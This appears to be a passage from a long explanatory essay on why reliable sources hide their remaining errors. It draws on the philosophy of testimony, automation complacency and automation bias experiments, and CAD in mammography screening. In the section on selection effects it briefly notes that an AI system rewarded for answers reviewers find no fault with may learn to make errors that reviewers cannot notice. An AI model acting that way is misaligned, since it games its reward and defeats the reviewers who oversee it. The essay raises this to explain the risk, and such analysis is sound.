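For source A, the ratio is 20% divided by 95%, or 0.21. When a claim from A looks fine, the chance that it is wrong falls from 10% to 2.3%. For source B, the ratio is 90% divided by 95%, or 0.95, and the chance falls only from 3% to 2.8%.

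Now suppose that a reader checks every claim that looks suspicious and no others, and that her checks always give the right answer. She catches 80% of A's errors and 10% of B's. B is more than three times as accurate as A, but she ends up with 27 false beliefs per 1,000 claims from B and 20 from A. (If she checked nothing, she would be much better off with B.)

If she assumed she had found every error, she would estimate A's error rate at 8%, which is slightly too low, and B's at 0.3%, which is a tenth of the true rate.

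The same source can resemble A for one person and B for another. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein argues that a doctor can usually recognise an implausible recommendation from a computer, while people who use AI systems outside their own field may not know what a good answer looks like. Stein's piece is an opinion essay, written with the help of chatbots and without data, but the argument fits the experiments by Richter and colleagues, in which firm knowledge protected people against false assertions.

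The ratio also depends on the kind of error. On the Royal Majesty, a steady map was good evidence against interference with the GPS signal but no evidence against dead reckoning. Looking again an hour later added nothing, because a second look is further evidence against an error only if it could reveal something the first look would have missed.

### Why the remaining errors are harder to see

Ordinary editing can produce a source like B. Suppose the first draft of a reference book contains 1,000 claims, of which 57 are wrong. Thirty of these errors are visible, meaning they look suspicious, and the other 27 are hidden. An editor corrects only what looks wrong to him, so he fixes 27 of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones. The published book then has 3 visible errors and 27 hidden ones, like source B.

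The editor has cut the error rate from 5.7% to 3%, but the chance that a claim is wrong when it looks fine is just under 3% in both the draft and the book. A reader who checks whatever looks suspicious would have less to check in the book, but she would end up with 27 false beliefs from either version.

When a process removes the errors people can see, a selection effect occurs, and errors they can't see make up a larger proportion of those that remain. Spell-checking, for example, removes misspelled words but leaves wrong words that are spelled correctly. Training an AI system against the faults its reviewers notice has the same effect.

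Some of these processes can also turn a visible error into a hidden one. If a spell-checker replaces a misspelled drug name with the name of a different drug, a nurse who would have queried the misspelling has no reason to query the replacement. Similarly, an AI system rewarded for answers that reviewers find no fault with may make fewer errors, or it may make errors that are harder for reviewers to notice.

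The selection effect does not occur if the same process removes hidden errors as fast as visible ones. Suppose a fact-checker has time to compare two thirds of the draft's claims with the original records, and chooses them regardless of how they look. If the errors are spread evenly, 10 visible errors and 9 hidden ones remain. About half of the remaining errors look suspicious, as in the unchecked draft, and the chance that a fine-looking claim is wrong has fallen to just under 1%.

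Tracing a visible error to its cause can also remove hidden errors. An editor who notices an impossible date may discover that the writer relied on a faulty timeline. If she then corrects everything that came from the timeline, she will also correct dates that looked reasonable. When a source's noticeable errors become rarer, a reader therefore needs to know how they were removed to tell whether the rest of its claims have become more reliable.

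### Whether listeners have to watch for signs

Philosophers have a parallel debate about testimony, meaning anything that one person tells another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, C. A. J. Coady used the terms "reductionism" and "anti-reductionism" in 1973 for the two main approaches. Reductionists treat believing a speaker as a kind of inference, for which the hearer needs evidence. Anti-reductionists treat it more like seeing or remembering, which people may rely on unless they have a reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that reductionists worry because the anti-reductionist view seems to allow someone to believe a random blogger simply because she knows nothing against him.

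Tyler Burge, an anti-reductionist, holds that a person is entitled to accept a claim that he understands and that someone presents to him as true, unless he has stronger reasons not to. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, reads Burge as saying that only reasons available to the person count, and that he does not have to look for them.

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, rejects any such general right to trust. She finds an argument for it implicit in Coady's work: people clearly gain knowledge from testimony, but they cannot usually confirm that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must be entitled to trust without confirmation. Fricker agrees that nobody can confirm the reliability of testimony as a whole, since children have to trust people in order to learn a language. But she thinks a hearer can often get evidence about a particular speaker on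 a particular occasion, and that this is enough.

For Fricker, a speaker is trustworthy if she is sincere and is competent on the subject. The hearer must always monitor her, which means that he would notice signs of untrustworthiness if there were any, and would respond to them. He doesn't have to investigate her, and most of the monitoring is unconscious. If he notices no signs, he may assume that she is sincere and that she is competent on everyday matters, such as her own name or what she had for breakfast. On subjects where people are often wrong, he needs to know something about her abilities.

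With source A, Fricker's monitoring makes a large difference. A hearer who believes everything accepts 100 errors, while one who notices every sign accepts 20. Burge's hearer falls in between, because he rejects a claim only if he happens to notice something wrong with it. If half of A's signs are obvious and the other half are visible only to someone looking for them, he accepts 60 errors. With source B, the difference between Fricker's and Burge's views hardly matters, since even the most careful monitoring would catch only 3 of the 30 errors.

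Source B also shows a gap in the requirement to monitor. Fricker asks the hearer to notice any warning signs, but this helps him only if errors usually produce them. A hearer who notices every sign from B meets her requirement and still misses 27 errors. Fricker partly anticipates the problem. She thinks that insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner but that honest mistakes are harder to detect, so she wants the hearer to know about the speaker's abilities on difficult subjects. In the example, this means knowing the base rate of error, which is nearly all he has to go on with a source like B. Fricker also observes that when a lot depends on the answer, people are less willing to believe a speaker without checking her credentials.

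She lets hearers assume sincerity because nearly all utterances that seem sincere are sincere. The equivalent figure in the example is the share of fine-looking claims that are correct, about 97% or 98% for both sources. It is this high for A because the hearer has noticed most of the errors and set them aside, and for B because there were few errors to begin with. A hearer who took B's figure as proof of his own vigilance would be mistaken.

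### What monitoring adds

*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) describes a proposal by the philosophers Goldberg and Henderson that people monitor what others tell them much as they monitor their own memories. When a person seems to remember something, an automatic process checks whether the memory is vivid and fits with her other beliefs, and she discounts it if it fails either check. Goldberg and Henderson also point out that gullibility depends on a person's surroundings, since a trusting person will pick up many false beliefs in one place and few in another. For example, a hearer who believes everything accepts 100 errors from source A but only 30 from source B.

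Herbert retells Goldberg's example of a gullible person, Polyanna, who never considers that a speaker might be lying or mistaken. She would believe what she heard even if she had good reason to doubt it. Goldberg thinks her beliefs are unjustified even when the speaker happens to be honest and correct. If Polyanna dealt only with source B, her results would look almost the same as a careful hearer's, and nobody could tell from them that she would do badly with source A.

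Michaelian argues that real hearers do little better than Polyanna at noticing lies. He uses averages from experiments on lie detection, in which people judged 77.9% of honest statements to be honest and 34.9% of lies to be lies. The remaining 65.1% of lies passed as honest. The ratio is therefore 65.1% divided by 77.9%, or 0.84, much closer to source B's than to source A's. If 100 statements in 1,000 are lies, a hearer with these abilities accepts about 701 true statements and 65 lies. Lies make up 8.5% of what she believes, compared with 10% for someone who believes everything. To avoid 35 lies, she has rejected about 199 honest statements. (This treats honest statements as true, which leaves honest mistakes out of the count.)

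Michaelian concludes that monitoring and blind trust are virtually equal in reliability. Shieber (2012), in *Against Credibility*, also argues that evidence on how speakers and hearers interact makes the requirement to monitor untenable. Michaelian's *The Evolution of Testimony*, a reply to Sperber and colleagues, attributes the reliability of communication mostly to speakers' honesty and much less to hearers' vigilance. On this view, ordinary conversation is like source B, in that people can mostly rely on it because most of it is true, and they notice few of the false statements.

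The evidence supports this conclusion for a speaker's manner, but not for warning signs in general. Michaelian concentrates on dishonesty and sets aside how people detect incompetence. Herbert, who is sympathetic to his argument, concedes that it is hard to see how such experiments could test whether people notice when a statement conflicts with their other beliefs. A hearer who can't recognise a liar by his voice may still notice that his story contradicts itself. For contradictions, the ratio could be as low as source A's or lower.

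Herbert's objection to monitoring is different and would hold even if monitoring worked. He argues that social norms against lying keep most speakers honest, so people who believe what they hear without checking it will mostly form true beliefs. He compares them to someone who draws marbles blindfolded from a jar of 90 red and 10 blue. She will usually draw a red marble, so she can be reliable without inspecting each one. If knowledge requires only reliability, monitoring is redundant.

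This may be right about knowledge. Someone who believes everything from source A is correct 90% of the time, and if that is reliable enough, she doesn't need to monitor the source. But monitoring would still remove four fifths of her false beliefs, which matters if she acts on them. Norms against lying also protect less against honest mistakes, because a mistaken speaker thinks she is obeying them.

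Michaelian separates reliability from sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. Beliefs from source B are reliable, since about 97% of them are true, but they are not sensitive. If a claim from B had been false, there is a 90% chance that the reader would still have believed it.

Such a belief can become sensitive later if evidence of an error would eventually reach the person. Michaelian bases this on Park and colleagues' study of discovered lies. The liar's behaviour alone exposed only about 2% of the lies, while information from other people helped expose about 52% and physical evidence about 31%. A person who has believed something for a year without hearing anything against it may therefore have better grounds than she had on the first day, but only if evidence of an error would have reached her by then.

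### When "I would have heard by now" is a good reason

Goldberg examined this kind of reasoning in a 2011 chapter called *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list five conditions that he sets for it. In plain terms, they are:

- There is a source that deals with the subject.
- The source reliably finds out and reports what happens.
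- Enough time has passed for a report to appear.
- No report has appeared.
- The person would have received a report if there had been one.

If all five of these conditions hold, the ratio is low, because silence is unlikely when the event has happened and normal when it hasn't.

Goldberg's *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* gives an everyday case in which the reasoning works. A sports fan worried that her team will trade its star player can reasonably take the absence of news to mean that the trade hasn't happened yet. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the team made the trade yesterday, and a 99% chance that she would have heard if it had. If she has heard nothing after a day, the chance of a trade is about 1 in 10,000.

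Goldberg contrasts this with a friend who refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades, on the grounds that he would have heard about it. The fall was real, but it had received relatively little news coverage. Suppose the friend initially thought a fall was 50% likely, and had a 1 in 5 chance of hearing about it if it happened. Hearing nothing should have lowered that probability only to about 44%, which is too high to justify a confident denial.

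Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that when a source covers a subject well, the absence of evidence good enough to justify believing something is itself good enough evidence to justify believing the opposite. But by Bayes' rule, the starting probability also matters. If the fan had been 90% sure that the trade would happen, and had a 90% chance of hearing about it if it did, silence would still leave a 47% chance that it had gone through.

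People can reason the same way about errors in a source, assuming that if a figure were wrong, somebody would have corrected it by now. This reasoning gives little reassurance about source B. Suppose a thousand people with about the same knowledge have read it, and each checked only what looked suspicious. They will all have missed the same 27 errors, so the lack of a correction is hardly better evidence than one reader's impression that a claim looked fine. It would be much better evidence if some readers had had time to check the claim against original documents and would have published any mistake they found.

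The inference is also common with machines. A radiologist makes it when she takes the lack of a prompt from a computer aid as a sign that a scan is clear. The officers of the Royal Majesty could have reasoned that if the GPS had lost its satellites, they would have known within a few minutes. The receiver detected the loss, and 33 hours was plenty of time for them to find out, but its alert never reached them, so the fifth condition failed.

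## Why people stop watching machines that rarely fail

An operator who relies on a machine to report its own faults can usually check the instruments herself too. But people check less often once a machine has worked well for a while. Checking less than they should is called automation complacency. Most of the experiments show busy people giving their attention to whatever seems to need it, although the word "complacency" suggests laziness.

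Definitions of automation-induced complacency vary, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, identify three elements that most share: a person is monitoring an automated system, she checks it less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. Researchers have argued most about the standard, because without one nobody can say that she checked too seldom.

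### How attention moves away from a reliable machine

Imagine a plant operator whose control system keeps a set of pressures within limits. She also has to fill in a log and answer the telephone. In her first week she checks the pressure gauges every minute, and each time the system has done what she would have done. Each check takes a few seconds and she learns nothing new from it, so she comes to trust the system. When she gets busy with the log and the telephone, she checks the gauges less often, because the pressures seem to stay within limits without her. Soon she is checking every five minutes, and later every twenty. The system keeps working, so she never learns whether she has cut back too far. When it does fail, a pressure rises out of range between two checks.

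Several studies support the individual steps. Merritt and colleagues cite one in which people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively. In two others, the experimenters moved the monitoring display to the centre of the screen, and people still missed failures. This suggests that people miss failures mainly because of how they divide their attention, and that the display's position contributes little, if anything.

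People seem to stop watching a reliable machine only when other work competes for their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review in *Human Factors*, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects both novices and experts, and simple practice does not overcome it. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe an Eastern Airlines jet that crashed in clear weather. The crew were concentrating on a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

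A person's own thoughts can also compete for their attention. Gouraud and colleagues describe a study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew an approach in a simulator and reported at set moments what they were thinking about. Their minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when they didn't have to handle the controls. They could have used the free time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated things. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that complacency frees up attention, which then drifts, though they admit that the drifting may come first.

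### An experiment with three tasks at once

The first experimental evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty non-pilots worked at a simple flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They had to keep a drifting marker on target by hand and manage the fuel in a set of tanks, while an automated routine watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants were supposed to catch those.

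For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed at about 88% of malfunctions, and for others it stayed at a little over half. For the rest, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. Participants detected 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed when its rate was constant, compared with 82% when its rate varied. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The 33% includes people whose routine missed nearly half of the malfunctions. They had good reason to distrust it, so its steadiness seems to have mattered more here than its quality. Quality probably matters too. Merritt and colleagues cite another study in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, although they still did worse than people doing the task by hand.

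In a second experiment, the participants had only the engine gauges to watch. They detected nearly every failure, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This shows that the failures were easy to see, but people missed them when they had two other things to do.

The more reliable routine was well worth having, even though the people using it missed most of its failures. According to Gouraud and colleagues, participants who did the engine task by hand detected a little over 70% of malfunctions. A routine that catches 88%, with a person who catches a third of the rest, finds about 92%. With the less reliable routine, the same calculation gives roughly 70%, about the same as people working by hand.

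### Rarer failures and trained operators

Airliner equipment fails far less often than a routine that misses one malfunction in eight. Gouraud and colleagues describe operators whose systems fail once in 10 million hours of use. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to such conditions with a version of the experiment in which the automation failed only once. Many participants who also had other tasks missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

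In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman had air traffic controllers handle simulated traffic with and without an aid that warned them when two aircraft were on conflicting courses. The controllers looked at the radar display less when they had the aid. When the aid failed to report a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less than those who caught it. Part of that difference may arise because controllers who spot a conflict keep looking at it, but this is less likely to explain why controllers looked at the radar less overall when they had the aid.

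In an earlier experiment in 1989, Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had people watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, some of them with an aid that pointed out conflicts. When the aid failed, early in the session and again near the end, the people relying on it detected conflicts about as well as those working without it. Neither group had any other task, so the result fits what Parasuraman and colleagues found when people only had to watch the engine gauges.

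Operators may still miss failures when monitoring is their only task. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, review decades of research showing that vigilance deteriorates quickly and reliably, and that motivation often does not prevent this. They complain that employers still assign monitoring work as if vigilance did not deteriorate. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, go further and argue that perfect vigilance is impossible for people. Both papers are about sustained attention in general, so they do not directly confirm the complacency experiments. But they suggest that people who detect nearly every failure in a half-hour session are unlikely to do so for a whole night shift.

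### Whether looking less is a mistake

The most serious objection to this research came from Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who pointed out in 2000 that a person who rarely looks at a reliable machine may be doing the right thing. She has other work, she can look at only one thing at a time, and the machine rarely needs attention. If it fails while she is properly attending to something else, she will miss the failure through no fault of her own. To show that she was complacent, a researcher would need to know how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often than that.

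Moray and Inagaki took their standard from signal theory. If a quantity rises and falls at most *W* times a minute, an observer has to sample it at least 2*W* times a minute to follow every change. In the 1960s, John Senders had applied this rule to people watching dials. A needle that swings back and forth up to three times a minute requires six looks a minute. By this standard, someone who looks twice a minute is complacent, and someone who looks twenty times is wasting effort. The standard depends on how often a person looks, so luck doesn't affect it. She can look often enough and still miss a failure, or look far too seldom and happen to catch one.

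The objection is strong against the 1993 experiment, because Parasuraman and colleagues counted missed failures without working out how often an ideal participant would look at the engine gauges while also steering and managing fuel. Perhaps nobody could have caught every failure. Still, the participants whose routine varied in reliability caught 82% while doing the same three tasks, so the other group could have done much better. Catching more failures may have made their steering worse, but the other group's choice would still need a defence, because that group had no reason to think steering mattered more than the engines.

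The signal-theory standard has its own problems. It is designed for following something that changes all the time, but a valve that jams once in five years does not rise and fall at any particular rate. It also leaves out the effort of looking and the harm a missed failure does. Finally, it assumes that people sample at a regular pace, and they don't. When researchers repeated Senders's experiment with modern eye trackers, people's decisions to look at a dial depended on where its pointer was and how fast it was moving.

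The less often a machine fails, the more time an operator spends looking for each fault she catches. Suppose that a fault does damage only if nobody finds it within ten minutes, and that each look takes three seconds. An operator who looks every ten minutes will catch every fault in time. If the machine fails once in 100 hours, she looks 600 times for each fault, which takes half an hour in total. If it fails once in 10,000 hours, she looks 60,000 times, which takes 50 hours. That is too long to spend saving a batch of biscuits, but it is well worth spending to keep a cruise ship like the Royal Majesty off a shoal.

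To make this calculation, the operator needs to know how often the machine fails, and she can't learn that precisely from a clean record. Suppose the machine has run for 1,000 hours without trouble. If it failed once every 333 hours on average, there would still be a 5% chance of a clean record that long. So she can be fairly confident that it fails less often than that, but she can't tell from her own experience whether it fails once in 1,000 hours or once in a million. If she treats the clean record as proof of near-perfect reliability, she may believe that she is looking as often as she should and be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

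### Measuring what people look at

Nasrine Bagheri and Gregory Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard for the simulated flight. Their *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, so that researchers can compare what participants did with the strategy that has the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was.

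This sounds odd, since a more reliable machine ought to need less watching, but the example of the ten-minute fault shows how it can happen. An operator who looks every twenty minutes makes half as many looks and catches half as many faults. Each look is therefore worth the same, up to one every ten minutes, and after that extra looks achieve nothing. If looking is worth the effort at all, she should do it every ten minutes. The failure rate determines whether she should watch the machine, but not how often. (Where the damage grows gradually with delay, the best rate does fall as reliability rises.)

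When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to existing data, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others. This supports Parasuraman and colleagues, because those participants had a worse strategy as well as worse results. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. If growing trust had made them complacent, their monitoring should have become less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance. The participants may have needed longer to learn how to divide their attention when the automation gave them so little to react to.

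J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey answered the objection another way in 2008, by recording what information people looked up. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated system that kept the air in a spacecraft cabin breathable. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings, but each item appeared only when they clicked on it and disappeared after a few seconds. The clicks therefore recorded nearly everything each person consulted.

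For every diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings a person needed to confirm it and calculated the share she opened before ordering the repair. Someone who opened three of four needed readings scored 0.75. A score of 1 meant a full check, and 0 meant that she had accepted the aid's diagnosis without checking any of the readings. Because the score did not depend on whether the aid was right, the researchers could measure complacency long before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

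Complacency was common. Participants often ordered repairs without opening all the information they needed to check the aid's diagnosis. Late in the experiment the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and five of the 24 participants (21%) followed it. These five had tended to check least throughout. The other 19 avoided the error, although many of them had not been checking fully either, so complacency made the error more likely but not inevitable.

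This answers the charge of circularity, because Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did not infer complacency from the mistake it was supposed to explain. It only partly answers Moray and Inagaki, because checking everything is not necessarily the best strategy. A person whose aid is nearly always right might sensibly open two readings out of four and get on with her other work. However, the experimenters had warned everyone that the aid could fail, and opening another reading took one click, so it is hard to argue that skipping checks was the best strategy.

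### Meeting failures in training

The same experiment tested whether seeing the aid fail during training would make people less complacent. All the participants were told that the aid might be wrong, but only half saw wrong diagnoses while they practised. That half were significantly less complacent afterwards, so seeing failures evidently had more effect than being told about them. They also checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though most still did not check them fully.

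A companion experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, showed that the benefit is narrow. It used the same simulation with 23 engineering students. This time, half of the students trained with an aid that raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. The students then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

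Students who had experienced missed alarms in training looked up about 19 items of information a minute during quiet periods, compared with 14 for students who had only heard that failures were possible. When the aid missed its first fault, 18% of the first group failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 80% of the second. But the training made little difference to how students handled diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, and 74% of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with hardly any difference between the groups.

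The wrong-diagnosis training had the opposite limitation. It made people check diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them look around more while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people seem to have learned that one function of the aid was unreliable while continuing to trust the other. That inference is reasonable if the functions fail independently. Because people learn this way, trainers have to demonstrate each kind of failure that matters, but they can only demonstrate the kinds they know about.

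Checking still protected the students who did it. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the earlier faults, and those who followed it had opened 49%. (A few of those who followed it had opened everything they needed just beforehand, which is a failure to understand the evidence and not a failure to look.)

It is not clear why 74% followed the wrong diagnosis in this experiment and only 21% in the earlier one. Experience of wrong diagnoses in training cannot fully explain the difference. Even if all five people who made the error in the earlier experiment were among the 12 or so who had not met wrong diagnoses in training, the error rate in that group would be only about 42%. The groups were small, so some of the difference may be chance, and neither percentage is a good estimate of how often working operators would make the mistake.

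The missed-alarm experiment also shows how quickly people can adjust. Only 22% of the students without the special training failed to notice the second fault that the alarm missed, down from 80% for the first. They had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. Researchers call this a first-failure effect, meaning that people cope much worse with the first failure they meet than with later ones. The difference has been large in some other experiments and small or absent in others. Where the effect occurs, it matters most for machines that hardly ever fail, because an operator may meet only one failure in her career.

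### Complacency as a label

Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents, made a more basic complaint in a 2004 paper with Erik Hollnagel, arguing that "complacency" only renames the behaviour it is meant to explain. An investigator might find that a pilot did not monitor the autopilot and conclude that he was complacent. Her only evidence of complacency is that he didn't monitor it. No evidence could prove her wrong, and her conclusion doesn't show anyone what to change.

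Accident reports provide some support for this. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes how a train nearly hit a group of track workers at Bessacarr, England, in 2015. All of the workers agreed that complacency had been a factor. They had walked back along the track that morning without stopping the trains, and nothing had happened, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. That experience explains their decision, and calling them complacent blames them without explaining anything more.

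The label "complacency" is also very common. When Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed track-worker accidents and incidents back to 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" came up in 75% of them, more than any other factor. Aerossurance warns that the figure may partly reflect how convenient the category is. Moray and Inagaki similarly wrote that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". On their view, an investigator who blames the operator's attitude and stops there may never ask why the machine gave the operator so little reason to look.

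Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed in 2012 that investigators should instead ask whether the person saw the risk and, if so, why she accepted it. At Bessacarr, the workers apparently underestimated the risk because nothing had gone wrong before. An operator who knows a machine can fail but has three more urgent jobs has accepted a risk she understands. Better information might help the workers, while the operator needs less to do or a quicker way to check.

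Dekker's complaint has less force against the laboratory work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey defined complacency in a way that let them measure it separately from its consequences, and their scores could have turned out to be unrelated to the errors. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) also offers an explicit account of how the effect might arise, using a computer simulation built from simple connected units that adjust with experience. Without including anything like an attitude, the simulation reproduces the decline in monitoring, the difference between constant and varying reliability, and the improvement when operators periodically regain manual control. Its designers already knew these results when they built it, so it shows only that such a mechanism could produce complacency, not that it does so in people.

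Researchers have made less progress in identifying complacent people in advance. The usual questionnaire, which is more than 25 years old, has people respond to statements such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller". This measures trust in machines more than willingness to watch them. Merritt and colleagues wrote new questions about monitoring and workload and gave them to 475 people online, who also read about imaginary situations in which they would have to supervise a machine while busy. Only the questions about monitoring predicted how often people said they would check the machine. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in their answers. The study did not observe anyone monitoring a real machine.

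## How a silent or mistaken aid misleads its user

A hospital pharmacist uses a program that checks each prescribed dose against the patient's weight and displays a warning when the dose looks wrong. One morning a doctor types 50 milligrams instead of 5, no warning appears, and the pharmacist hands over the drug. This is an omission error, meaning she failed to act because the aid gave no alert. That afternoon the program flags a correct dose as too high, and she lowers it without opening the dosing table on her desk. Following the aid's wrong advice in this way is called a commission error.

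Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots and automation in the 1990s, attribute both errors to automation bias, which means using an automated aid's output in place of one's own search for information. Automation complacency concerns how seldom someone watches a machine, rather than what she does with its output. The two overlap because a person who takes silence to mean all is well has no reason to look. The officers of the Royal Majesty were complacent about the GPS, and they also made an omission error when they left the ship on its course partly because no alarm had sounded.

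### Students with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment they published in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on the map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into its red zone. Half of the students also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

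The aid gave no message for six of 100 events and a wrong message for another six. Students with the aid failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%, so the events were easy enough to notice. When the aid gave a wrong message, students followed it 65% of the time, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong messages.

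Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those who did not. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer right on the 12 that it got wrong. The students would have been better off without the aid if a mistake on one of those 12 events mattered more than 1.8 times as much as a mistake on one of the other 88. That could easily be true of real equipment, because the situations an aid handles badly are often unusual, and unusual situations can be dangerous.

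### A false fire message in the cockpit

Trained pilots made the same errors. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots flew a simulator with computer screens in place of most of the cockpit dials. During the flight, a false message announced an engine fire. The engine's other readings were normal, and none of the other signs of a real fire appeared. Every pilot shut the engine down, though in a questionnaire the pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to establish a fire. Afterwards, 67% of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

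The shutdown is easier to defend than the memories. An airliner can fly on its remaining engines, while an engine fire can destroy it, so a pilot might sensibly rather lose a healthy engine than ignore a real fire. But checking the engine readings takes only a moment, and the pilots evidently thought they had more evidence than the message. The experiment also had no comparison group that heard about the fire from a colleague instead of a computer, so it does not show how much of the behaviour was due to automation.

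False memories like these make it hard for people to learn from the mistake. A pilot who remembers a fire light believes he checked the message against independent evidence, so he will see no need to act differently next time. Such memories can also mislead accident investigators, because a sincere witness may describe a check that never took place.

### Effort, authority and shared responsibility

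Psychologists have proposed three causes of automation bias. First, following an aid saves people the effort of gathering information themselves. Second, people may believe the machine has more expertise than they do, and discount evidence that contradicts it. Third, they may treat it as a colleague and leave part of the job to it, much as people often work less hard in a group than alone.

Putting the contrary evidence in plain view can separate saving effort from deferring to authority, because people who only wanted to save effort would then use it, while people who deferred to the machine would still discount it. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a plane's computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, each time with different figures for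 how often the computer and the gauges were right. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and had no clear preference when the two were equally reliable. A similar scenario about a possibly overheating car engine also produced no overall preference for the computer.

Skitka concluded that people follow wrong advice mainly because they don't look at the other evidence. The scenarios support this, but their conditions were easy. The students had plenty of time, read both pieces of evidence in a few sentences, and knew exactly how reliable each piece was. In the spacecraft simulation by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, a few people opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis, so a failure to look cannot be the whole explanation.

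An inflated opinion of the machine does not seem necessary either. In the flight simulation, the aid's messages were right 94% of the time, but on average the students thought they were right only 82% of the time. They followed the wrong messages even though they underrated the aid. Their opinion still made some difference, because those who thought the aid gave bad advice more often followed bad advice less. (At one point Skitka's text states the reverse, but the correlations in the report run this way.)

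The evidence on shared responsibility is suggestive but weak. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load" responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. But they answered that question after the flights, so they may just have been describing how they had flown.

Skitka also tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. But the pairs did no better than the students flying alone, for either kind of error. Each member of a pair may have left the monitoring to the other, or to the aid. However, the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so some pairs may have had little more attention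 to spare than one person.

### Mammograms without a mark

An aid's silence can also affect experts whose job is to look. In breast screening, computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas of an X-ray that may contain a cancer. It is meant to draw the attention of the person reading the X-ray to things she might overlook, not to certify the rest of the image as clear. A British trial with 50 readers found that the marks did not significantly change the share of cancers they caught. But the computer missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how readers behave when it fails.

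For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a harder set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The computer had marked the right place in 10 of the cancers and only the wrong place in 11, and had left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers saw the cases with the computer's output, and 19 others saw them without it. For each case, the reader decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

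| Correct decisions | Readers with the aid | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference was for the unmarked cancers, where readers with the aid recalled fewer than half as many as readers without it. Some of these cancers were probably impossible to see. When Alberdi and colleagues left out six such cases, readers recalled 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers with the aid and 54% without it.

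The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they designed the second half of the study only after seeing the surprising results of the first. The readers with the aid also recalled somewhat fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly, and the aid's silence is unlikely to explain that gap. These readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If the 9-point gap for correctly marked cancers measures that reluctance, the aid's silence could explain only about 16 of the 25 points for unmarked cancers. This correction is crude, partly because the 9-point gap could be due to chance.

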